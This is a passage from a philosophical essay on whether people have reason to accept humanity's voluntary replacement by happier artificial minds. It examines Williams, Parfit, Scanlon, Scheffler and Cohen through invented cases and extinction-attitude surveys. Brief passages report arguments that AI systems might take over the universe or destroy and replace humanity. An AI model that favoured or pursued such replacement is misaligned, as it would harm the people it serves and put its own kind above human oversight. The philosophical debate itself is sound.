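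On the other hand, artificial minds might be closer to us than any visitor from space. The shared history that Pugh and colleagues describe is partly cultural, and machines that learn from human books and conversations share some of it. Grau's answer about the silicon neighbours also supports this, because an everyday concept of humanity that includes them might stretch to artificial people who had grown up among us. Someone who saw artificial minds this way, as Hanson does, might not see two sides to choose between. But the silicon neighbours had parents and childhoods and have lived alongside us all along, whereas a mind that can copy itself and never grows old would have much less in common with us.

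Williams's distinction between racism and the human prejudice becomes less useful when applied to artificial minds. He could say that the only question about animals is how we should treat them, because animals can't argue with us. Artificial minds that understood arguments and cared about the outcome could speak for themselves, as oppressed people have done. People could still be loyal to humanity, but they would have to justify that loyalty to the minds it excluded.

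## If Williams is right, who has a reason to accept succession?

On Williams's view, the happiness of artificial minds gives someone a reason to make way for them only if a sound deliberative route leads from her subjective motivational set (S) to doing so. One person's S can differ greatly from another's, so people can differ in the reasons they have, as well as in how they would justify their loyalty to humanity. The thesis therefore doesn't settle whether humanity has a reason to accept succession, and the answer has to be worked out for each person.

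Consider three invented people, Ana, Ben and Carla, and suppose the facts are as favorable as possible to the replacement argument. Artificial minds can be conscious, their lives would be much happier than human lives, and humanity could dwindle by consent over a few centuries, as Shiller proposes. Since the three agree about the technology, any difference between their reasons comes from what they care about.

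### Ana

Ana, a vet, cares about any creature that can suffer or enjoy its life. She also loves human beings, with their jokes and grudges, and wants there to be plenty of them after she dies. She has always assumed that machines feel nothing.

In this example, Ana is wrong about machines. Once she drops that belief, her concern for conscious creatures covers artificial ones too, without any further argument. Outside the example, nobody knows whether such minds are possible. Experts see a 50 percent chance that conscious digital minds will emerge by 2050, according to PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds*, an interview with the psychologist Lucius Caviola. If such a mind existed and Ana was about to delete it, she would have a reason not to, even if she thought it was a spreadsheet. But Williams says that an unknown fact gives someone a reason only if it bears closely on what they are doing,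 so it is much less clear that a fact about minds in 2200 gives her a reason now.

It is also unclear how much her concern gives her a reason to do. As a vet, she treats whatever animals come through the door, but she has never wanted people to breed more dogs so that there would be more happy dogs. If she feels the same way about artificial minds, she has a reason to see that people treat them well, but not yet a reason to help make any. For that, she must also want there to be more happiness, or have another desire that leads her to want this when she thinks about it. If she does, she has an internal reason to help bring happy artificial minds into existence.

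Ana's wish for happy artificial minds gives her a reason to accept the end of humanity only if human beings are in the way. Similarly, if her town needs a new hospital wing and the obvious site is an old orchard she loves, her wish for the wing gives her a reason to let the orchard go only if the wing can't be built anywhere else. Shiller says that human beings are in the way, because resources are finite.

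How much humans are in the way depends on how many of them there are. In the invented calculation earlier, the Earth could support either 10 billion humans at a welfare level of 50 or 40 billion artificial minds at a level of 90. If a billion humans stayed, they would use a tenth of the resources, and the rest would support 36 billion artificial minds. Total welfare would be 3,290 billion units, compared with 3,600 billion under full replacement. So Ana could have over 90 percent of the welfare and still keep a billion people. Her reason to want the last billion gone is only as strong as her wish for the remaining 9 percent, and she has to weigh it against everything she feels about human extinction.

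Ana may well conclude that she has most reason to refuse. She doesn't have to convert her love of humanity into welfare units to weigh it against her wish for a happier world. Wilson notes that people often respond to utilitarian demands, such as higher taxes for the rich or giving up meat, by agreeing that these would increase welfare but denying that this is a decisive reason for them. Ana can say the same about the last 9 percent. But if she cared far more about total welfare than about people, she could have most reason to accept replacement.

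Many people with her concerns want both kinds of mind. A commenter on Nina Panickssery's *Why I am not a successionist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that his preference for humans conflicts with his wish to further joy "in all its embodiments". For now he would like a world with lots of humans and lots of sentient AIs. Another commenter proposes that people with ordinary values should get everything within a billion light years and impartial maximisers the rest of the reachable universe. A third replies that this is a bad deal for ordinary people today, who would risk everything they care about for a small chance of somebody else's utopia. The objection also applies to Ana. The orchard and the hospital can exist side by side, but she has to consider how likely the builders are to leave the orchard alone.

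Imagining replacement in detail can make someone want it more or less. Ana might like the idea of a world without misery, but then picture the last primary school closing and the last few hundred people going through other people's photographs. If she no longer wants replacement after picturing this, her earlier wish gave her at best a doubtful reason to accept it. But she finds it easier to imagine a school than the contentment of billions of strange minds, and she would be deliberating badly if she imagined only what came easily. She ought to try to picture one artificial life going well, in as much detail as she can, and that may strengthen her wish again.

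An advocate of succession might accuse Ana of inconsistency. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who want to delay AI for supposedly impartial reasons are usually relying on an unstated preference for the human species. This is a fair challenge to someone who claims to care only about welfare, but Ana never claimed that. If the post makes her notice how much she cares about humanity in particular, she has learned something about her own S, and Williams's account doesn't require her to treat that concern as a mistake.

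### Ben

Ben lives in Wales and is raising two daughters, one of them adopted, in Welsh. He conducts a choir and has spent twenty years helping to restore an old slate railway. He wants all this to go on. He has never thought about conscious machines, but he can't bear to see an animal in pain, so his S shares at least a little with Ana's.

It is less certain that correcting his beliefs would move him. In a poll by the consultancy Public First, 5 percent of respondents thought that the most advanced AIs could feel pain, while 70 percent thought that a goldfish could. Only 30 percent thought that people should treat an AI equally even if it could feel on the same level as a human, and only 25 percent thought that a human-level AI should have the right to refuse a task. According to PRISM, Caviola has found that some people deny consciousness even to a perfect emulation of a human brain. Many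 people therefore either resist the belief that an AI could be conscious or accept it without being much moved. Their answers don't settle what they have reason to do, because quick answers to a poll aren't the result of sound deliberation.

Sutton's comparison of AIs with children looks more promising, since Ben cares most about his children. His adopted daughter strengthens the comparison, because he already knows that his love for her doesn't depend on shared DNA, so he can't dismiss an artificial child just for lacking it. He also sees bringing up children partly as handing things on, and an artificial mind could learn Welsh, sing the alto line and look after the railway. A commenter makes a similar point to Panickssery, suggesting that the wiser advocates of succession may be imagining a successor they could love as people love their grandchildren, though the commenter would want to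 meet one first.

The commenter is right to insist on meeting one. Ben came to love his adopted daughter by looking after her. Before that, he knew there were children without parents and wished them well, but he didn't love them as he loves her. If he brought up an artificial mind, he might come to love it too. He doesn't gain that relationship by hearing that engineers in California have produced "children of humanity", any more than by hearing that a stranger has had a baby.

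If he does come to love one, though, he would have a reason to protect it and to object if someone wanted to switch it off, which is the point of Sutton's remark about the button. He would still have no reason to want it instead of his daughters or their children. Parents who have a third child don't expect the first two to make way. Ben expects to die before his daughters and leave them the house, so in one sense he accepts being replaced. But he accepts that his children and their children will carry on after him, and accepting replacement by AI would mean accepting that this will stop. Panickssery says she values every generation in such a chain, and values her children regardless of whether they produce grandchildren. A father who feels that way won't regard his daughters' generation as a means to something better.

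So the comparison takes Ben some way towards caring about artificial minds but gives him no reason to make way for them. If humanity were certain to die out anyway, though, it would give him a reason to want something left behind that knew the songs. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them from extinction, yet they want artificial successors in reserve. Ben could reach the same position from much more local concerns. Panickssery also thinks it is worth trying to build a worthy successor if extinction is nearly inevitable, but rejects the idea that people should choose extinction because the successor would be better.

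It is hard to say whether Ben's route could go further, because Williams draws no sharp line between deliberation and conversion. Wilson calls the concerns a person could reach his "extendible" motivational set. It lies somewhere between the concerns he can already find in himself and those he would have with every error and bias removed, and she thinks we can grasp its extent only through examples. One of her examples is a suicidal teenager whom no argument can persuade at the time. Wilson thinks we may restrain her because we know she will almost certainly be glad of it later. We know this from long experience of how most such teenagers come to feel. Nobody has comparable knowledge about people like Ben, so an advocate of succession can't be as confident that he would be grateful after ten years with an artificial friend.

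He might also come to accept replacement for a bad reason. The LessWrong author Jan Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that progress in AI and its risks are painful to think about, and that this creates an audience for ideas on which replacement is desirable, heroic or inevitable. Suppose Ben reads frightening news for a year and then feels relief on hearing that humanity's task was always to give birth to something greater. If his relief depends on the false belief that nobody can prevent replacement, his new wish gives him no reason, just as the thirsty man has no reason to drink petrol. If it depends on no false belief, the wish is harder to dismiss, since a comforting thought can be true. The fairest check is whether he would keep the wish once he understood why the story appealed to him. His love of Welsh should face the same check, and would probably pass.

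### Optimistic internal reason statements

An advocate who tells Ben today that he has a reason to welcome artificial successors is making a guess about Ben, which philosophers call an optimistic internal reason statement. Williams seems to have first used the phrase, as "optimistic internal reason claim", near the end of *Internal and external reasons*, without defining it. While asking what people could mean by external reason statements, he remarks that real examples are harder to find than he had suggested, because the speakers are often making an optimistic internal claim instead. People who insist that the patient has a reason to take his medicine are usually making one.

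An optimistic statement of this kind is an ordinary internal reason statement made before anyone has found the deliberative route, and it can be false even if the speaker means well. The speaker should therefore be able to say what he is relying on. If he tells Ben, "You couldn't stand it when the dog was ill, and these minds can feel what the dog felt," he appeals to something in Ben's S and gives him a line of thought to follow. "You must see that a happier universe is better" doesn't identify anything in particular in Ben's S. If Ben asks why that is a reason for him and the advocate only repeats the sentence, the advocate has probably gone back to making an external claim.

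The guess can also seem correct afterward even if it was false when the advocate made it. A stirring speech might make Ben want succession and believe that he always had a reason to want it. Williams discusses this possibility in the case of Owen Wingrave, whose family might use moving rhetoric to persuade him to join the army. Owen would then have the motive, and a reason that depends on it, but this would not show that he had any reason to enlist before they persuaded him.

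### Carla

Carla cares only that human beings continue to exist. She has read Shiller and the utilitarians, has no false beliefs, and has imagined the artificial utopia in as much detail as anyone can. She agrees that its inhabitants would be happier than people are, but the prospect doesn't move her.

If Williams is right, Carla has no reason to accept replacement, not even a weak one that her loyalty outweighs. Her beliefs are already true, and she has already done the imagining. She has nothing to weigh, since the happiness of artificial minds does not bear on anything in her S. An advocate of replacement can still call her cold-hearted, and he may have a reason to try to change her. In the questions and answers that close *Internal and external reasons*, Williams says that we have reason to encourage others to have a sense of fairness, for instance because we have one ourselves. Someone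 who cares about artificial minds could say the same about that concern. But this would give the advocate a reason to encourage the concern in Carla, without giving her a reason to accept replacement.

She can still have reasons to care what happens to machines. If AI could protect humanity from an engineered plague, she would have a strong reason to want it built. If mistreated artificial minds might turn on us, she would have a reason to treat them well. But she lacks Ben's reason to leave successors behind if humanity dies out anyway, because a universe full of happy machines that remember us is no better to her than an empty one. *Why I reject the longtermist argument*, another post on the effective altruists' forum, points out that an asteroid would leave a dead or barely habitable world, whereas AIs that destroyed humanity would presumably build a civilisation of their own. The post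 calls the second outcome a "catastrophe of replacement". Ana has a reason to prefer a replacement to the asteroid, Ben may have one if the new civilisation keeps some of what he loves, and Carla has none.

Carla may still need to deliberate about what counts as the continued existence of human beings. Panickssery, considering the same problem in her own case, would accept an extremely gradual improvement of humanity in which each generation comes from the last and endorses it, as our ancestors slowly became us. She isn't sure whether she would agree to have her own genes edited one at a time until she became her own distant descendant, but thinks she might if she could reflect on each step and endorse it. She also allows that a complete and faithful simulation of her family's evolution, run at enormous speed, might be acceptable. Carla could decide any of these cases either way. If she decided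 that the slowly altered descendants were human beings in the sense she cares about, she would have a reason to accept a future that looks, after a million years, a good deal like succession. That future would still differ from Shiller's, in which artificial minds take the place of human children.

Williams warns that we seldom know that someone has no route to a motive. It would be even harder to know that someone was Carla, because nearly everyone who loves humanity loves other things as well, and people are often wrong about what is in their S. An advocate of succession can therefore always suspect that a person who rejects it hasn't finished thinking. But if he says so every time he fails to persuade someone, nothing could ever show that he was wrong. Our uncertainty is a reason to be careful about saying that someone has no route, but it doesn't show that she has one.

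### Considered refusals

Real people come closer to Carla than this might suggest. Panickssery knows the case for succession well and concedes a good deal of it. Its defenders usually ask her why value should depend on biological humans, and she agrees that a definition of value that required them would be hard to justify. But she says the question misses the point, because she opposes replacement out of a preference for her own kind. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she objects to successionists' denial that this preference counts at all. In the comments she adds that it would be odd to tell other people to prefer her family to theirs. She wants them to be free to prefer their own, and expects most people to share her wish for the species to survive.

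Her position fits Williams's account closely, though her post doesn't discuss him. She has heard the argument and sees that nothing she cares about leads her to its conclusion, but she doesn't claim that the universe is on her side. One commenter writes, "You have judged. What else is there?" Another disagrees. He says he has a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him and works hard to suppress it, so the fact that biology gave her a preference for her own kind doesn't show that she should keep it.

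He is right that an inborn drive needs a second look. Under Williams's test, Panickssery can ask whether her preference for her own kind survives when she understands its origin and considers it alongside everything else she cares about. A wish to hurt opponents usually does badly on this test, since it conflicts with friendship and with most people's idea of who they want to be. Her preference seems to have survived so far. That is a fact about her, and the commenter, who also wants joy in every form, could apply the same test and reach a different conclusion.

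*Alignment and succession*, a LessWrong discussion, gives a tougher reply to refusals like hers. It says that if everyone simply pursues their own desires, succession will follow anyway, because AI researchers will get the powerful systems they want and those systems will then take the universe. On this view, people who decline to say what is really valuable are left with "might makes right". The forecast may be correct, but if Carla expects the researchers to win, she has all the more reason to organise against them. Williams also never held that one desire is as good as another, and he lets us call the husband brutal.

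### What people say about human extinction

Recent psychological research on attitudes to human extinction gives some idea of how common people like Ana, Ben and Carla are. In its first survey, of 183 Americans, *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) found that 78 percent thought extinction would be bad. The better respondents expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction was. They were close to neutral on whether a new happy person makes the world better, averaging 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7. Ana needs a wish to add happy beings to the world before she has a reason to create artificial minds, and many people seem to lack that wish or have it only weakly.

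Schubert and colleagues based their main experiment on a thought experiment from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. About 1,250 British participants ranked three outcomes. In the basic version, these were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everybody. Participants who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying, or between 80 percent and everybody dying. Someone who chooses the second difference thinks that extinction is uniquely bad, worse than its death toll alone would make it. Other participants saw variants of the outcomes, and the researchers repeated the study with 855 Americans.

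| Version | Found extinction uniquely bad, Britain | Found extinction uniquely bad, US |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

The sterility version is closest to Shiller's proposal, because humanity ends without anyone being killed. Most participants still ranked universal sterility as the worst outcome, so people must object to more than the deaths in extinction. In Britain, removing the deaths doubled the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad. The American increase was smaller and just missed statistical significance. However, sterility in the experiment is involuntary, whereas Shiller's last generations choose to have fewer children.

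The utopia version gives an advocate of succession limited support. It raised the British figure by 26 points over a mere reminder of the long term, so a fair number of people seem to care how good the future would be, and the replacement argument promises a very good one. But the participants compared a happy human future with a world in which no humans will ever live and "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". Ana would find that loss uniquely bad because of the happiness, Ben because of the culture and Carla because of the people. All three would give the same answer, so the results can't show which of these reasons people have. At most, they suggest that few people care only that humans exist, because the quality of the future would make no difference to such people.

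The more recent *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Matthew Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from three surveys conducted between 2022 and 2024, two in the United States (185 and 251 people) and one in China (143 people). Between 66 and 70 percent said that human extinction in the next hundred years would be bad, 7 to 9 percent that it would be good, and 21 to 27 percent that it would be neither. The most common reasons people gave for thinking it bad were the loss of all human progress, the failure of our duty to protect future generations and the pain of the people who died. Most participants imagined a violent catastrophe, but on average they also thought painless extinction would be bad.

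Their results also illustrate how someone can have a reason to do something without having most reason to do it. In one American sample, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When Coleman and colleagues asked another sample to rank it among eight issues, it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. People who say they have a reason to protect humanity's future evidently think they have stronger reasons to do other things. An advocate who finds that many people have some reason to welcome artificial minds should likewise expect them to have stronger reasons to keep what they would have to give up.

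In another experiment, half of the 568 American participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size. The training did not affect how they ranked extinction against other issues. Coleman and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that people's priorities are fairly fixed, or that they already reason in roughly this way. If priorities are fixed, the calculations behind the replacement argument will change few minds, though such brief training falls well short of the deliberation Williams describes.

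None of these experiments includes a flourishing successor, and there seem to be no published experiments on AI succession. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, asked about AIs that might one day feel pain, not about succession. *A reflection on the posts I have written*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions a survey of the movement's members with an item on digital minds, so this small and unusual group may have been asked a more relevant question. Commenters on Panickssery's post disagree about what most people would think. One finds it plausible that most people would accept some form of succession on reflection, while another thinks it highly likely that most would prefer that AI not replace humanity in the foreseeable future.

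An experiment could separate Ana, Ben and Carla by adding two outcomes to the original three. In one, people gradually stop having children and much happier artificial minds live on. In the other, those minds also keep human languages, music and unfinished projects. Ana should prefer both to an empty planet, Ben should care a great deal which of the two happens, and Carla should think both are as bad as extinction by asteroid. Participants could answer once at the start and again after several days of argument with people who disagreed with them, which would be closer to sound deliberation than any survey so far. But Williams's question is about each person, so even if nine out of ten participants still rejected succession at the end, Ana would have her reason to want happy artificial minds to exist.

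## If Parfit or Scanlon is right, must people accept succession?

Carla cares only that human beings go on existing. If Williams is right, she therefore has no reason to accept replacement, but if Parfit or Scanlon is right, she may have one. The happiness of artificial minds could count in favour of her accepting replacement even though nothing in her S responds to that happiness, just as Parfit's indifferent man has a reason to avoid a future agony that he doesn't care about now.

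But there may also be external reasons to want humanity to continue, as Grau pointed out, and these would hold even for people who find the subject boring. What Carla ought to do then depends on which external reasons exist and how strong they are. Parfit and Scanlon answer this very differently, and neither answer leads directly to Shiller's conclusion.

### Reasons from two points of view

Parfit thinks that facts give us both impartial and partial reasons. Partial reasons are reasons to care especially about ourselves and the people close to us.

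Parfit (2002), in *What We Could Rationally Will*, illustrates this with an earthquake. You and a stranger called Black lie in slowly collapsing wreckage, and rescuers can save either Black's life or your leg. Parfit says that if the choice were yours, you would have sufficient reason to choose either. You could rationally choose your leg because that would be much better for you, or Black's life because you can regard her well-being as mattering as much as yours, and dying is much worse than losing a leg. But if Black is young and can expect a good life, she can't rationally give up her life to save your leg.

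Parfit thinks we can compare impartial and self-interested reasons, though only very roughly. In *On What Matters*, he imagines that you can either save yourself from an injury or save a stranger's life in a distant country. He thinks either choice would be rational, whether you would lose one finger or both legs. *Conflicting Reasons* (Parfit 2016) contrasts this with Sidgwick's view that there are no truths at all about how strong these reasons are relative to each other. Parfit thinks impartial moral reasons decisively outweigh many self-interested reasons, but that people often have sufficient self-interested reasons to do what makes things go worse.

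Suppose that a woman's attachment to humanity gives her a partial reason of this sort. She could then rationally refuse to let happier artificial minds replace humanity, and her neighbour could rationally accept it. Williams could say that the two women have different reasons because they care about different things. On Parfit's view, both women have both reasons, and each may act on either.

Parfit might not count her attachment. His partial reasons concern ourselves and those to whom we have close ties, and nobody alive has close ties to people who will be born in 2900. He was also suspicious of partiality in general, writing in *Reasons and Persons* that "our reasons for acting should become more impersonal" (quoted in Adams 1989, *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*). In *On What Matters*, he writes that if we are the only rational beings in the universe, it matters even more whether we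 shall have "descendants or successors" over the next billions of years, without saying that they must be human.

Having sufficient reason to refuse also doesn't make refusing morally right, since Parfit thinks people sometimes have sufficient reasons to act wrongly. Likewise, he says that anyone who rejects act consequentialism, the view that the right act is always the one with the best results, may have to admit that people sometimes have decisive impartial reasons to act wrongly. So an engineer might have decisive reason to trick people into a much happier artificial future, even though doing so would be wrong.

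Parfit's test for what we may do to people is whether they could rationally consent to it if they knew the facts. Most people could probably rationally consent to a gradual and comfortable decline of humanity if it would make way for something far better. Killing people to make room is a harder case for him than Black's, because nobody could rationally consent to die for a stranger's leg, but the gain here would be enormous. However, Parfit also says that it often matters whether people actually consent, not only whether they could. On his view, then, Shiller is right to insist that replacement be voluntary, however much good it would do in total.

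### How much would human welfare have to count?

In the invented calculation, human welfare totals 500 billion units and artificial welfare totals 3,600 billion. Someone loyal to humanity would rank it higher only if she counted each unit of human welfare more than 7.2 times as much as a unit of artificial welfare. Ten times as many artificial minds would raise that threshold to 72.

Because Parfit's comparisons are rough, she can sometimes rationally refuse. Suppose any weight from 5 to 50 is reasonable. At a break-even point of 7.2, some reasonable weights favour humanity and others favour the artificial minds, so she may choose either. At 72, every reasonable weight favours the artificial minds, and she would be irrational to refuse. A wider range only raises the number of happy minds needed to make refusal irrational, because some number of them will outweigh any fixed weight.

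Impartial totals can become large. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, reviewing a book by Samuel Scheffler, gives 10 to the power of 16 as a fairly conservative estimate of how many future people there will be if humanity avoids early extinction. On that figure, she says, raising the chance of imminent extinction by 0.00001 percent is roughly as bad as an event that wipes out a tenth of the population throughout the next century. Greaves is explaining why it matters so much to protect future people, but on Shiller's assumptions the same calculation would support replacing them.

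The human side of the comparison can grow too, because humans would also have descendants, but whether it does depends on which humans a person is loyal to. Suppose one woman gives extra weight to every human who will ever live, while another gives it only to those alive now and counts later humans the same as artificial minds. Suppose also that replacement would deprive living people of all their welfare, so that they have as much at stake as possible. The table shows the weight each woman would need to give for the comparison to favor humanity.

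| Generations counted | Weight needed if loyalty covers all future humans | Weight needed if loyalty covers only living humans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 63 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 621 |

Over ten generations, artificial minds would have 36,000 billion units and the nine later generations of humans would have 4,500 billion. The second woman therefore needs a weight of 63 to raise the 500 billion units of living people to the remaining 31,500 billion. The first woman's weight applies to all 5,000 billion human units, so she never needs more than 7.2. On Shiller's terms, living people lose little, so the second woman would need a far higher weight.

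Her position is common in other matters. A man will do a great deal for his children, something for grandchildren he hasn't met, and hardly anything for a particular descendant in the thirtieth century. If partiality requires a relationship with each person it favours, it can't reach very far into the future. The philosopher Jay Wallace suggests how someone could care about the distant future without such relationships. He thinks that people who love humanity itself have reason to be concerned about future generations, and that we shouldn't understand this as a direct concern for the fate of each future individual.

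If that is right, a weight on each unit of human welfare is a poor model of loyalty, and it also leads to absurd choices. Suppose the land and energy that support one human being with a welfare of 50 could instead support four artificial minds with a welfare of 90 each, or 360 in total. Someone who multiplies human welfare by 7 would count the human being's welfare as 350, and so would not keep a single human being. Someone who multiplies it by 8 would count it as 400, and so would not let one human birth give way to four artificial minds. Hardly anyone who loves humanity thinks like this. A person who loves humanity has a very strong reason to want enough people for families, languages and music to carry on, and a much weaker reason to want 10 billion people instead of 9 billion.

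A woman like this could accept a great many artificial minds, provided that a sizeable human population remained. Keeping a billion people would mean giving up 310 billion units of welfare in the original calculation, and 3,550 billion if engineers could fit in ten times as many minds. Both losses are less than a tenth of the total in their case, so she can say she is asking for a small share. A strict impartialist will answer that 3,550 billion units are worth much more than 310 billion, whatever share they make up, and that at some point the amount must outweigh her reason too. She can resist him only by denying that the reason to create happy minds keeps growing with their number.

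### Scanlon on what it is to value something

In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon rejects the idea that valuing something always means trying to bring about as much of it as possible. Someone who values friendship is loyal to her friends and makes time for them. She wouldn't betray a friend to bring about two friendships between other people, and if she did, we would doubt that she understood friendship. Someone who values music has reason to listen to it attentively, but no particular reason to keep it playing in empty rooms.

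Scanlon thinks of the value of human life in a similar way. For him, appreciating it mainly means seeing reasons not to kill people, to protect them and to want their lives to go well. These are reasons to treat people in certain ways once they exist. Someone who took the same attitude to artificial persons could agree that such persons would have wonderful lives worth protecting without concluding that she should help fill the Earth with them.

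An advocate of replacement might reply that happiness is different, since we do seem to have reason to promote it and to reduce suffering. Scanlon doesn't claim that nothing is worth promoting, and relieving someone's pain is plainly worth doing. But, as with the animals Ana treats, a reason to make creatures happy isn't yet a reason to make more of them. Parfit's view gives the advocate more support, because he thought it defensible to say that we can benefit someone by causing them to exist.

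### Who can object?

Scanlon's theory of right and wrong, contractualism, requires that we be able to justify our conduct to each person it affects. An act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any set of principles that allowed it. Scanlon thinks we owe this justification to everyone who exists, has existed or will exist, and not to beings who might have existed but never will.

Suppose a country's citizens refuse to build artificial minds. Nobody can complain about this on the minds' behalf, because no mind has lost anything. If the citizens did build them and made them miserable, the minds would have a serious complaint. So contractualism can condemn people for creating artificial minds badly, but not for failing to create them.

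Living people, by contrast, can object to principles that would sacrifice them to future minds. Someone driven off her land to make room for data centres can complain of losing her home. Small benefits to many future minds cannot add up to outweigh her complaint, because Scanlon compares objections one at a time. In his example, a technician is lying under fallen equipment in a television station, suffering extremely painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match that many people are watching. Scanlon thinks that we must rescue him at once, however many viewers there are, because no single viewer has a complaint anywhere near as serious as his.

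Numbers matter more to Scanlon when the complaints are equally serious. If artificial persons already existed, and a power shortage meant that either one human or four artificial persons would die, the example of Jones couldn't be used to argue for saving the human. Contractualists, like Kantians, therefore have a reason to be cautious about building such persons in large numbers.

Shiller's proposal is harder to object to because it forces nobody. Under a principle that let people choose artificial children until there were no human ones, a historian who writes for readers centuries away would lose much of the point of her work. But a principle that met her objection would have to pressure other people into having children they don't want, and they could object more strongly than she can. The human beings who would never be born have no complaint. Scanlon's contractualism doesn't require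 Carla to accept voluntary replacement or her neighbours to prevent it.

Scanlon says that what we owe to each other is only one part of morality in the ordinary sense, so people may still have other reasons to care whether AI replaces humanity. Parfit wanted him to include some of those reasons in the theory. He urged Scanlon to drop two restrictions, so that people could combine their complaints and could reject a principle because things would go worse under it, even if it would be worse for nobody in particular. Otherwise, he argued, Scanlon couldn't explain what is wrong with using up resources when this changes who will be born. If Scanlon agreed, an advocate of succession could reject the principle that lets people refuse to be replaced, on the grounds that it would lead to a far less happy future. The protection that contractualism offers humanity therefore depends on keeping those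 restrictions.

### Scheffler on why we care about the future

None of this identifies a positive reason to want human beings to go on. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler (2018) argues that some of our strongest reasons to care about future generations depend on our existing attachments and our disposition to preserve what we value, rather than on a duty to promote the good. Greaves describes four kinds of these reasons.

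- Reasons of interest come from the fact that much of what we do is valuable partly because people will live after us. Few philosophers, for example, would be content to write for nobody.
- Reasons of love come from love of humanity. Anyone who loves it will find the prospect of its destruction distressing, as she would if it were a person.
- Reasons of valuation come from things we prize, such as beautiful singing, hilarious jokes and warm family celebrations, which would end if humanity soon died out.
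- Reasons of reciprocity come from mutual dependence. Future people depend on us for their existence, and we depend on them for some of the value of our lives.

Scheffler is discussing extinction, which is different from succession by artificial minds. A mathematician might be content for machines to use her theorems, but a cancer researcher would have spent her life on a disease that her successors can't catch. It is also uncertain whether artificial minds could carry on our singing and jokes. Wallace observes that nearly all meaningful human activities depend on the limits of our biology, and that they might seem to lose their value if we changed those limits too dramatically. He is concerned with genetic enhancement, but the same doubt applies to singing by artificial minds that can't go out of tune.

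Only love of humanity clearly gives a reason to want human beings in particular. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, also puts attachment first. Scheffler had argued in an earlier book that our lives get much of their meaning from contributing to the well-being of later people, but Metz thinks our attachment to humanity better explains why we should care so much about its end. This seems right about people who never expected to leave anything behind. A retired bus driver with no children or unfinished projects may be just as dismayed at the end of the world as a novelist.

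Greaves objects that reasons of love and valuation hardly answer the question in Scheffler's title, *Why Worry About Future Generations?* If we tell someone who asks this that she loves humanity, she can ask why she should love it. Greaves suggests that people love humanity because they recognise that future people matter, impartially considered. Scheffler's reasons would then be a by-product of the utilitarian account he hoped to replace.

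If Greaves is right, the reasons Scheffler describes count little against succession. Happy artificial persons would have impartial value too, and love that merely tracked impartial value ought to transfer to them. Scheffler's defenders can answer that love doesn't work this way in other cases. A man may love his wife for her real qualities, but it doesn't follow that he should leave her for someone with more of them. Her qualities help make his love reasonable, but so does their history together.

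Williams could accept nearly everything Scheffler says, since Scheffler starts from what people already value. An externalist who wants to criticise someone indifferent to humanity's end has to add that humanity deserves love whether or not anybody feels it. Wallace cites Johann Frick, who argues that humanity has final value (value for its own sake) and that the things with this value include our sense of history, our cultural traditions and the relationships between parents and children.

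### Cohen on keeping what we have

G. A. Cohen's conservatism about existing value also gives a reason of this kind. *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, by Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, describes one of his examples. A college exists to give undergraduates an excellent education and admits no one else. Some new professors propose admitting doctoral students because this would make the undergraduate teaching even better. An older professor replies that they should consider what the college is as well as what good it might do, and that its identity is worth preserving.

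Cohen separates two thoughts in this reply. The professor may value the college because it is his, as a musician keeps the battered instrument she learned on, which Cohen calls personal valuing. The professor may also value it as a fine thing that exists, which even outsiders have reason to preserve. Cohen calls this particular valuing.

If humanity is only personally valuable, only human beings have a reason to keep it. If it has particular value, everyone has a reason not to let it end, including people who feel no loyalty to it and any artificial minds that come to exist. Advocates of replacement could then no longer claim that only they have a reason that holds for everyone. They would have to argue that the gain from replacing humanity outweighs the loss, and Cohen concedes that it can.

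Cohen would also reject Shiller's list of improvements, at least in part. Asked whether he would use genetic manipulation to eliminate envy, he says that he wouldn't want to remove all our bad features, because they are part of what makes human beings the creatures we cherish. His answer is easier to accept about envy than about cruelty. Cohen's reason would still apply if the transition were painless, as Shiller proposes, because humanity would end even if its last members were well cared for.

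### Partiality for humanity, and its limits

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu think that bio-conservatives, who oppose altering human nature, would do better to rely on reasonable partiality than on Cohen's unusual theory of value. They borrow an account of national loyalty from Thomas Hurka, who thinks that partiality to a group depends on the good its members have produced and the history they share. A former SS soldier shares a history with his old comrades, but that history is evil, so it gives him no reason to favour them. A perfect clone of a man's wife would have all her good qualities, but he would have no history with her.

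The three authors argue that humanity meets both conditions, since it has produced science, art and a good deal of welfare over its shared history. They add that a person's well-being may also be at stake, because her life may lose meaning if she can't see herself as part of a common human enterprise. They then allow us to save humanity rather than an objectively more valuable alien civilisation, "at least up to a point".

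They also address something very close to Shiller's proposal. When we choose whom to save from a burning building, partiality for humanity can only break a tie. But choosing what kinds of beings to create doesn't involve weighing one existing group's interests against another's, and we don't harm a being by never creating it, so even a fairly weak partial reason can be enough. They conclude that partiality can give us reason to refuse to replace humans with superior "post-humans", even if the change would clearly be better from an impartial point of view. They note that Robert Adams briefly suggested something similar in 1979. Savulescu's own 2010 essay had leaned the other way.

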